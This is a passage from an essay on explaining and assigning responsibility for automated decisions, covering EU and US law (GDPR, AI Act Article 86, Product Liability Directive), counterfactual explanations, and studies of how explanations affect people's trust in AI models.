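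Some states and cities go further. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, a public summary of the results and notice to candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age, so it wouldn't have tested the age discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The law also doesn't require employers to find out why a particular applicant scored badly. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller found problems with enforcement in December 2025. California has regulated automated decisions in employment since October 2025.

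Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, deals most directly with the gap between vendor and employer. Mills reports that under this law an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it relied on AI. Employers there have good reason to ask a vendor for test results before buying, because they will have to answer for the decisions even if the vendor never explains the scores.

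## European law on explaining decisions and proving causes

In the European Union, people affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation. For products sold from 9 December 2026, new rules make it easier to win compensation for an injury whose cause nobody can fully trace.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court documents as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

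Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that these details didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

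CK then turned to Vienna's Administrative Court, which found signs that the information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment made for the operator rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought that the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
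- the formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to apply it to CK's case.

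The GDPR has special rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates scores and its customers make the decisions.

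This is easy to apply when an operator refuses everyone below a cutoff, but harder when a recruiter sees a score alongside a résumé. Rejected applicants in Europe could then face the same shortage of evidence as those suing Workday.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had disputed this for years. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that the GDPR contains no such right, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the binding articles, which let people contest an automated decision and give their view of it. That is hard to do without understanding the reasons for the decision.

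A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the person's data the company used. The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

The court held that simply handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The points table for the Public Safety Assessment would probably meet this standard, since a defendant can work through it by hand, but the weights of a deep network clearly would not. Disclosing the weights would remove the proprietary opacity but leave the customer with the inherent opacity.

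The word "actually" also matters, because an explanation that only sounds right would not meet the Court's standard. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK about a favourable result, but the operator seems to have acted on an unfavourable one. The Court said that, if so, the company must explain the difference. This standard is a problem for any company that explains its network with a simpler imitation.

### Counterfactuals as a legal standard

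For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept as sufficient a different kind of explanation, in which the company says to what extent a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual about the model.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in 2017, because they don't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. Their method searches for an altered file x′ that minimises

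λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The function d measures how different the two files are, and a larger λ puts more weight on reaching the wanted output. The result is the smallest, or nearly the smallest, change that would have reversed the decision.

Which changes count as small depends on d, which a person has to choose. No one can tell from the data whether a different postcode is a bigger change than one fewer unpaid bill.

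Suppose that a phone company requires a score of 560, and that a deep network gives a customer 540 (all the numbers are invented). Her file includes an unpaid bill of €60. The company tries some changes:

| Change to the file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | Refused |
| Delete the unpaid bill | 566 | Accepted |
| Record the bill as paid late | 551 | Refused |
| Replace her postcode with that of a nearby district | 563 | Accepted |

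The company could truthfully tell her either that she would have got the contract without the unpaid bill or that she would have got it with a different postcode. If told about the bill, she will check whether it is hers and, if not, use her right under the GDPR to have the entry corrected. If told about the postcode, she may object to being judged by her neighbours, and she might have a discrimination claim if postcodes in her city closely follow ethnic origin.

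Hearing only about the bill could also cost her money. If the bill is genuine, she may pay it, apply again and be refused again, because her file will then show a late payment rather than no bill. The statement was true, but she could not make the change to her file that it described.

A company that can choose between true counterfactuals has good reason to mention the bill and leave out the postcode. The Court didn't say how many counterfactuals a company must give or who chooses them. A national court could reasonably ask for the effect of changing each item in the file, along with any realistic steps the customer could take. For a file with 30 items, that means a few dozen runs of the model, which would take almost no computing time.

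### What a company using a deep network could truthfully say

The judgment doesn't discuss deep networks, and the company in this example would have to be careful about what it claims:

| Statement to the customer | Could the company truthfully make it? |
|---|---|
| "We used these 30 items about you." | Yes, from its records |
| "The model learned from earlier customers' payments, and nobody wrote its rules." | Yes |
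| "Among customers with scores like yours, 12 per cent stopped paying." | Yes, if it has kept track |
| "Without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 566." | Yes, after running the model again |
| "An unpaid bill always costs 26 points." | No, because the effect can depend on everything else in the file |
| "The unpaid bill was the reason we refused you." | No, because a different postcode would also have changed the result |

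These true statements describe the procedure well. The principles are harder to explain, because the company doesn't know what general rules the network has learned, or whether a short list of rules could describe it. If judges insist on general rules, companies can't honestly explain a deep network and will have to use interpretable models for such decisions. Companies can keep their networks if judges accept counterfactuals, which seems more likely because the Court itself suggested them and cited official guidelines that don't require a complex explanation of the algorithm. Even requiring general rules would probably do little harm to credit scoring, where interpretable models often predict about as well as deep networks.

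Either way, the customer has to trust the company's numbers. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must let her verify its accuracy. The Court replied that she is entitled to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but it didn't give her a way to check the calculation herself.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the Vienna expert wanted. The judges in Loomis's case, by contrast, ruled against him without seeing how COMPAS weighs its factors.

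Confidential disclosure works well for a formula, because a court's expert can check it against the score. With a deep network, the expert also needs to run it to confirm both counterfactuals and look for others that the company left out.

Counterfactuals also reduce the conflict between explaining decisions and keeping the model secret, because a few of them reveal very little about the rest of the model. A company that refuses to give even those will struggle to argue that it is only protecting its formula.

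### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text. A person may ask for an explanation if three conditions are met:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, made a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and some public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
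- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so it also covers decisions a recruiter makes after reading a score. The recruiter's employer would have to explain what part the score played. The people suing Workday would then learn whether the software had scored them and whether the score mattered. It is less clear whether Article 86 entitles them to know why the score was low. An employer might argue that "the software rated you as a poor match,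 and we interviewed only good ones" covers the main elements of the decision.

That would be a weak explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This reading matches the Court of Justice's reasoning on the GDPR, and judges may well adopt it. But a deployer often rents its software and can't run tests on the model, so it can pass on only what the vendor provides.

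Article 86 also leaves out most of the medical systems discussed earlier. X-ray software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which places it under Annex I instead of Annex III. A patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn why a network classified an X-ray as normal.

### The date that now applies

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

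Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, and the Omnibus did not postpone that chapter. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the dates of obligations the amendments don't specifically address are unchanged.

People will probably have to wait until 2 December 2027 to use the right to an explanation in Article 86, for two reasons. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),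 so the deployer of any system in use today can claim this exemption. A court might still decide that the right belongs to the affected person and should not depend on these rules, but the text makes that difficult.

The exemption could last well beyond 2027. It also covers new copies of an older system, so a bank could buy credit-scoring software in 2029 and not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 if the same unchanged model first went on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not affect the GDPR's right to an explanation, which someone in CK's position can use now.

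Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, criticises the AI Act for overregulating and demanding too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. That may be true for companies, which still face the same requirements later, but an exemption with no end date is a real loss for someone who wants an explanation under Article 86.

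### Compensation when nobody can trace the cause

An injured person may want compensation more than an explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It explicitly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

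The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date.

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Council of the European Union (2024) said one reason for revising the rules was that evidence about increasingly complex technology, including AI, is difficult to gather. The directive therefore helps claimants in two ways.

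The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can order the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Such an order could help a great deal with a deep network, because a claimant would learn more from test results broken down by type of patient than from a copy of the weights.

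The second is a set of presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
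| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or a causal link (or both) is likely | Whichever of the two is too hard to prove, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The Omnibus may temporarily weaken the presumption about safety rules, because claimants can't rely on a breach of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices until those requirements apply in August 2028.

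### A missed collapsed lung

Suppose a hospital uses software launched in 2027 to sort emergency X-rays. The software rates a patient's X-ray as normal, so nobody looks at it for six hours. The patient has a collapsed lung and suffers lasting harm. Neither the patient nor the hospital knows why the software's neural network missed it.

A radiologist testifies that the collapse is visible on the X-ray, which makes the claim plausible. The manufacturer has to disclose its test results and let the patient's expert run the software. If it refuses, the court will presume that the software was defective.

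The expert tests the software on 200 X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, and it misses 60 of them, while comparable products miss 20. The comparison alone doesn't prove a defect, because under the directive a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. But the court must also consider any failure to fulfil a protective purpose, and the software's whole purpose is to find such patients quickly. The court could reasonably conclude that people are entitled to expect better than missing three in ten.

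This still doesn't show that the defect harmed this patient, since a sound product might have missed the same X-ray. If comparable products miss only cases that this one also misses, they would have caught 40 of the 60. The probability that the defect made the difference is then

(60 − 20) / 60 = 67 per cent

In some countries, including Germany, a judge normally has to be close to certain of a fact, so 67 per cent might not be enough. But under the directive's presumptions, a court that finds the software defective will presume that the defect caused the harm, because a delayed diagnosis is typical of such a defect. If even the defect is too hard to prove, the patient can rely on the presumption for technically complex cases by showing that a defect is likely. The directive gives no percentage for "likely".

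The manufacturer now has to find out what happened, and it is best placed to do so. It could show that the X-ray was badly blurred and that comparable products also miss the collapsed lung. Or its engineers might add a chest drain to the image, see the predicted probability of a collapsed lung rise from 8 to 91 per cent, and realise that the network has been recognising the treatment instead of the disease. If they learn nothing, the presumption stands and the manufacturer pays. It can't reduce the damages by blaming the hospital's doctors, though it may recover some of the money from others under national law.

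The manufacturer could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. Countries may exclude this defence for some products. It would be hard to use here because researchers warned in 2018 that networks might rely on chest drains. If a simple test would have revealed the problem, a manufacturer can't escape liability just because its own engineers don't understand the network.

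The result changes if the software misses only 30 of the 200 X-rays and a sound product would miss 20. The probability that the defect caused the patient's delay is then (30 − 20) / 30, or 33 per cent. Even if the court initially presumes a causal link, the manufacturer can argue that the patient would probably have had the same delay with a sound product.

### Demanding an explanation or paying for not having one

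The GDPR requires a company to explain its decision however complex the model is. The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, does not require anyone to explain the network, but the manufacturer may have to pay if the cause remains unclear. This avoids what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody is held responsible.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale criticised the first approach in 2017, arguing that people harmed by an automated decision mostly want something done about it, and that independent audits of a system's inputs and outputs could help more than individual explanations. CK's case supports them. More than five years after a final ruling in her favour, she was still in court over a contract worth €10 a month. An explanation wouldn't give her the contract, and few people would persist for so long. If each customer sees only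 their own explanation, nobody may notice that the model treats a whole district unfairly.

But people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, as Austria's social affairs ministry notes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025). The woman with the unpaid bill can't have a false entry corrected if she doesn't know that it affected the decision.

Manufacturers can object that presumptions will sometimes make them pay for harm they didn't cause. In the example with 60 missed X-rays, all the patients could win, although a third of them would have had the same delay with a sound product. In the example with 30, the defect harmed a third of the patients, but all of them could lose. All-or-nothing compensation leads to such mistakes when the evidence is only statistical. It seems fair to make manufacturers bear the risk of paying for harm they didn't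 cause, because they chose to sell a network they couldn't explain and can test it far more cheaply than a patient can. Compensation doesn't repair the software, but the prospect of more claims gives the manufacturer a reason to do so.

A more serious weakness is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't compensate people simply for being refused a loan, a phone contract or a job, so neither CK nor Mobley could use it over their refusals.

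The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have narrowed this gap. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The directive would have applied to claims under national law for many kinds of harm, including discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose money or a job opportunity because of an automated decision can still claim compensation under the GDPR or national law, but they have to prove the cause without that presumption.

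## Whether decision-makers need an explanation before relying on a prediction

European law requires some companies to explain their decisions and makes others pay when nobody can explain theirs. These rules don't settle whether a judge, a social worker or an employer should rely on an unexplained prediction. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

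### What an explanation is for

One purpose of an explanation is to catch a mistake in the case at hand. An explanation helps with this if the model is sometimes wrong, the person using it knows things the model doesn't, and the explanation shows whether those things matter. Screeners in Allegheny County who knew that a father was in jail could have discounted a high score if they had known that his records produced it. The explanation would have to identify what actually caused that family's score, since a plausible but false list of factors would lead screeners to discount the wrong scores. But workers in the same county made up for many faulty scores without an explanation, apparently by relying on the original records.

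People also want explanations so that they can contest decisions. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have obeyed rules that he didn't know. Vredenburgh calls what he lacks informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put one's interests to those in power, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. The argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

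- People can't avoid some powerful institutions, such as courts and welfare offices.
- These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can engage in informed self-advocacy.
- People can't do that without explanations, even if they have some evidence that something went wrong.
- Giving explanations doesn't cost decision-makers too much.

Vredenburgh supports the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what to make of a "red" score. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, which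 states the rule and the main reasons for using it.

An explanation of the rule a system follows can expose a mistake without tracing how it arose in a particular case. To detect welfare debts, Australia's government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose that a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and claims benefits in the others. The algorithm assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, so the worker seems to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits. Anyone who knows that the algorithm averages income can see why this is wrong.

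Someone who wants to know what to change needs causal information. Vredenburgh asks for general facts about the world, such as what makes people more likely to repay a loan, along with the lender's rules. Knowing these encourages people to become better borrowers rather than improve a number on their file. But an applicant could become a better borrower and still be refused because the model relies on something else, so they also need to know what changes would have led the model to approve the loan.

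Vredenburgh's fourth premise, about cost, is the hardest to defend for deep networks. Vredenburgh proposes letting institutions use a complex model and explain it with simpler, approximate rules, with experts available for free to help people understand and challenge decisions. Vredenburgh accepts that some models may be too complex for this to work. In those cases, the right to explanation rules out a model that leaves people unable to understand how to follow the institution's rules, if the stakes are high and the institution is distributing harms or things people are entitled to.

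Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. The disagreement matters less when something other than an explanation can fix the problem. The Australian worker mainly needs someone to cancel the debt, and an official who checks each fortnight's payslips could do that without explaining anything. If no official does, the worker has to make the case against the debt, which requires knowing the rule.

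### Who is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives a different reason to worry about unexplained predictions. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it does and the owner decides how to use it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

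Learning machines don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting, with costly results. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building had told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and that such cases will become more common because society won't give up these machines.

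The argument's standard for control is too high. A drug company can't predict which patient will suffer a rare side effect, but we still hold it responsible for testing the drug and warning people. Matthias replies that statistics, such as 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly, don't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a company that knows the error rate can decide whether it is acceptable. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning. The problem is also smaller for a model whose weights stay fixed after training, because its owner can test the same model that people will use.

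Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the usual problem is that too many people are responsible, rather than no one. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. If the lorry drives itself, software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all owe that account.

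Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from explaining its causes. A driver who has an accident can say that he took every precaution and that the accident was beyond his control, without giving a detailed causal account. A company that uses an opaque network can likewise explain why it chose the network and how it tested it, without knowing why the network made a particular error. But such an answer wouldn't satisfy someone who suspects that their religion contributed to an unfavorable prediction. And when many people owe an answer, each may say that the others are responsible.

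Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, in moral accountability, in public accountability, and in the active responsibility of engineers and others to prevent harm. A causal explanation of one prediction would fill none of them completely. To judge culpability, for instance, investigators need to know who chose the model, what tests those people ran and which warnings they ignored. Investigators can find this in records, if those exist.

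| Purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Catch an error in this case | A faithful causal explanation of the prediction, or independent information about the case |
| Contest the decision | The data and the rule, with the reasons for using that rule |
| Know what to change | Counterfactuals about the model, and knowledge of what causes the outcome in the world |
| Assign blame | A record of who chose, tested and used the model, and what they knew |

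### Explanations that give the wrong reasons

A company that uses a black-box model can try to meet these needs with a post-hoc explanation. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that current methods such as LIME and SHAP can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support blame. Its main objection is that these methods use a simpler model to describe a complicated one.

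One example is an invented law school that chooses students by their college grades, on a scale up to 4, and their scores on the LSAT, an entrance test marked out of 180. On data for 150 students, a linear rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and the school explains it with a straight line that nearly matches the curve around an LSAT score of 165. At a score of 175, the minimum average grade is about 3.0 on the line, but the network requires at least 3.4. A student with that score who raised her average from 2.9 to 3.1 because of the explanation would be rejected again.

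Babic and Cohen compare such methods to a clerk who doesn't know why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that not having one was the reason. The pattern is real, but it may have had nothing to do with the decision. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could just as well have given the lack of one as the reason.

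The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield doesn't think decision-makers always need to give the actual reason for a decision. As Babic and Cohen describe her view, a bank can justify refusing a loan with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income. They respond with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never cites it against white defendants. Each stated reason is legitimate, but it hides the racism behind the sentence. Their reply is convincing because the defendants who most need an explanation are the ones a merely acceptable reason would mislead.

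But Babic and Cohen's criticism of local explanations goes too far. LIME would normally fit a new line near each student, so the student with 175 would get a more accurate one. They reply that the school would then be giving students inconsistent explanations and would be insincere with at least one of them. But a curve has different slopes in different places, so the explanations conflict only if the school presents each as a rule for everyone.

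The school could also run the network again with higher grades and tell the student that 3.4 would have been enough. Babic and Cohen accept that letting people experiment with a model has limited benefits, and their argument isn't directed at this practice. Their case against simplified imitations is strong, but it doesn't apply to every explanation of a black box.

Babic and Cohen recommend using an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In their example, a school could admit anyone whose LSAT score divided by 100, plus grade average divided by 2, exceeds 3.5. A student with an LSAT score of 170 could then work out that she needs a grade average above 3.6. In criminal justice, they would accept a less accurate model to get this clarity. They don't want to ban opaque models everywhere, because some tasks involve thousands of inputs and a simple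 rule may not do as well.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. They argue that it can help doctors understand how a system behaves and justify decisions they make with its help, and that it can make doctor and system more accurate together. The claim about accuracy has to be tested by experiment. Hatherley had been more critical of post-hoc explanations in 2023.

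### Relying on what nobody can explain

People already rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London thinks it matters more to patients whether a treatment or system works than whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues set out London's argument before answering it.

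Some patients have suffered because doctors trusted an explanation too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease returning, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. Laypeople seem to share some of London's priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

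An important weakness in the comparison with drugs is that drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while networks are usually tested on how often their predictions match the records. The pneumonia models passed that kind of test even though acting on them could have killed patients with asthma. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that better predictions don't guarantee better health, because the result depends on how doctors and patients respond. London's argument is therefore strongest for systems that have passed a trial of their actual use. The child-welfare score in Colorado came closer to this standard than most, since children whose teams could see it had fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

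Another argument, made by Zerilli in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, is that human decisions are as opaque as those of deep image networks. In both cases, we could in principle describe every small step, but the description wouldn't help us understand the decision. We accept explanations of a judge's decision that cite beliefs and aims, for example that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a model is often enough to assess whether its decision was justified, provided the account also tracks how the model behaves.

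The argument depends mostly on that condition. The law school's straight line fails it for the student with an LSAT score of 175, and so do the reasons given by a language model that doesn't follow its stated principle in the next case. Babic and Cohen also reject the comparison with people. Judges may not know their true motives, so we can't require them to report them, but we can choose a model whose workings we can read. A faulty score can also affect more people than one judge's hidden prejudice, because it can repeat the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it.

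Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting a black box if it is reliable. On their view, a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can explain that process. The evidence for reliability includes tests of the software, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, and its record in earlier use. They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a result still has to decide whether acting on it is right for the patient.

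The trouble is that reliability measured on past cases can fail when conditions change. Suppose that a network flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and 10 per cent of those who don't (invented numbers). In a hospital where 30 per cent of patients have it, the share of flagged patients who are ill is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79 per cent

In a clinic where only 2 per cent have it, the same calculation gives 16 per cent. The network hasn't changed, but a doctor who trusts its flags as much as before will usually be wrong. The X-ray networks that recognised hospitals failed more badly, because their ability to detect disease also fell at a new hospital. Acting on a model's predictions can also make its track record unreliable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of crime forecasts that lead to more policing in some neighbourhoods, which can keep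 crime figures there high.

An explanation wouldn't correct the clinic's 16 per cent, which the doctor can find only by counting how many flagged patients turn out to be ill. But it could have revealed the metal markers to the X-ray researchers before they tried the network elsewhere. Reliability checks and explanations therefore protect against different failures. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, likewise doubt that either high accuracy or an explanation of each decision is enough to answer medical professionals' worries. Blackman and a co-author reviewed the arguments on both sides in medicine and find a compelling case against letting black boxes act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

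Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability may be the wrong goal. People want it in order to justify decisions, prevent discrimination or resolve disagreements between a model and an expert, and they can often pursue these aims directly. For example, an employer worried about discrimination can compare how often a model recommends similar men and women. This is good advice when people know what could go wrong, but it wouldn't have uncovered the asthma pattern, which the pneumonia researchers found by reading one of their models.

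### Trust that is felt and trust that is warranted

An explanation is useful if it brings a person's willingness to rely on a model (felt trust) closer to the reliance that the model's performance in similar cases justifies (warranted trust). Sometimes this means making people trust the model less.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss this. Suppose that doctors make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right 80 times, and give the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice. Without explanations, they accept 70 per cent of its correct advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90 and 80 per cent (all invented numbers):

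| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, model right 80 times in 100 | 56 + 12 = 68 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Correct decisions, model right 50 times in 100 | 35 + 30 = 65 | 45 + 10 = 55 |

In the first row, the explanations seem to help, but only because the doctors follow a good model more often. They have become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so their decisions suffer when the model gets worse. A fair experiment must therefore include cases where the model gives wrong advice.

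In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. A standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with heat maps raised it by 4.4. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Chance could easily explain the difference between those two drops. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, which should have been a warning, but they didn't reliably protect the clinicians from being misled.

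In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school entrance exam questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they trusted it more without having better reason to.

People don't always use a model better when they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested about 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), mostly by asking them to estimate the prices of New York apartments. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more closely when it was useful, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra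 information distracted people from an apartment's unusual features.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so some kinds may help even though the average doesn't show it. But the result doesn't support the common assumption that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model.

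These experiments mostly test whether explanations help people catch errors in the case at hand, the first of the four purposes. They don't show that explanations are useless to someone contesting a decision, who has more time and a strong reason to look for mistakes. They also don't test what engineers can learn from explaining many predictions.

### What a judge needs

The argument about contesting decisions is strongest for judges, because they use the power of the state against people who can't walk away. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar argues more generally that the public must be able to know how governing power works and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

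A causal trace of the score would meet only part of this need. Suppose it showed that being 20 years old raised a defendant's score by one step. The defendant could check the age and the arithmetic, but might also object that courts shouldn't hold youth against people. To answer, the judge would need a reason for counting age, which can't be found by studying how the model works. An open formula allows this argument because both sides can see that age counts.

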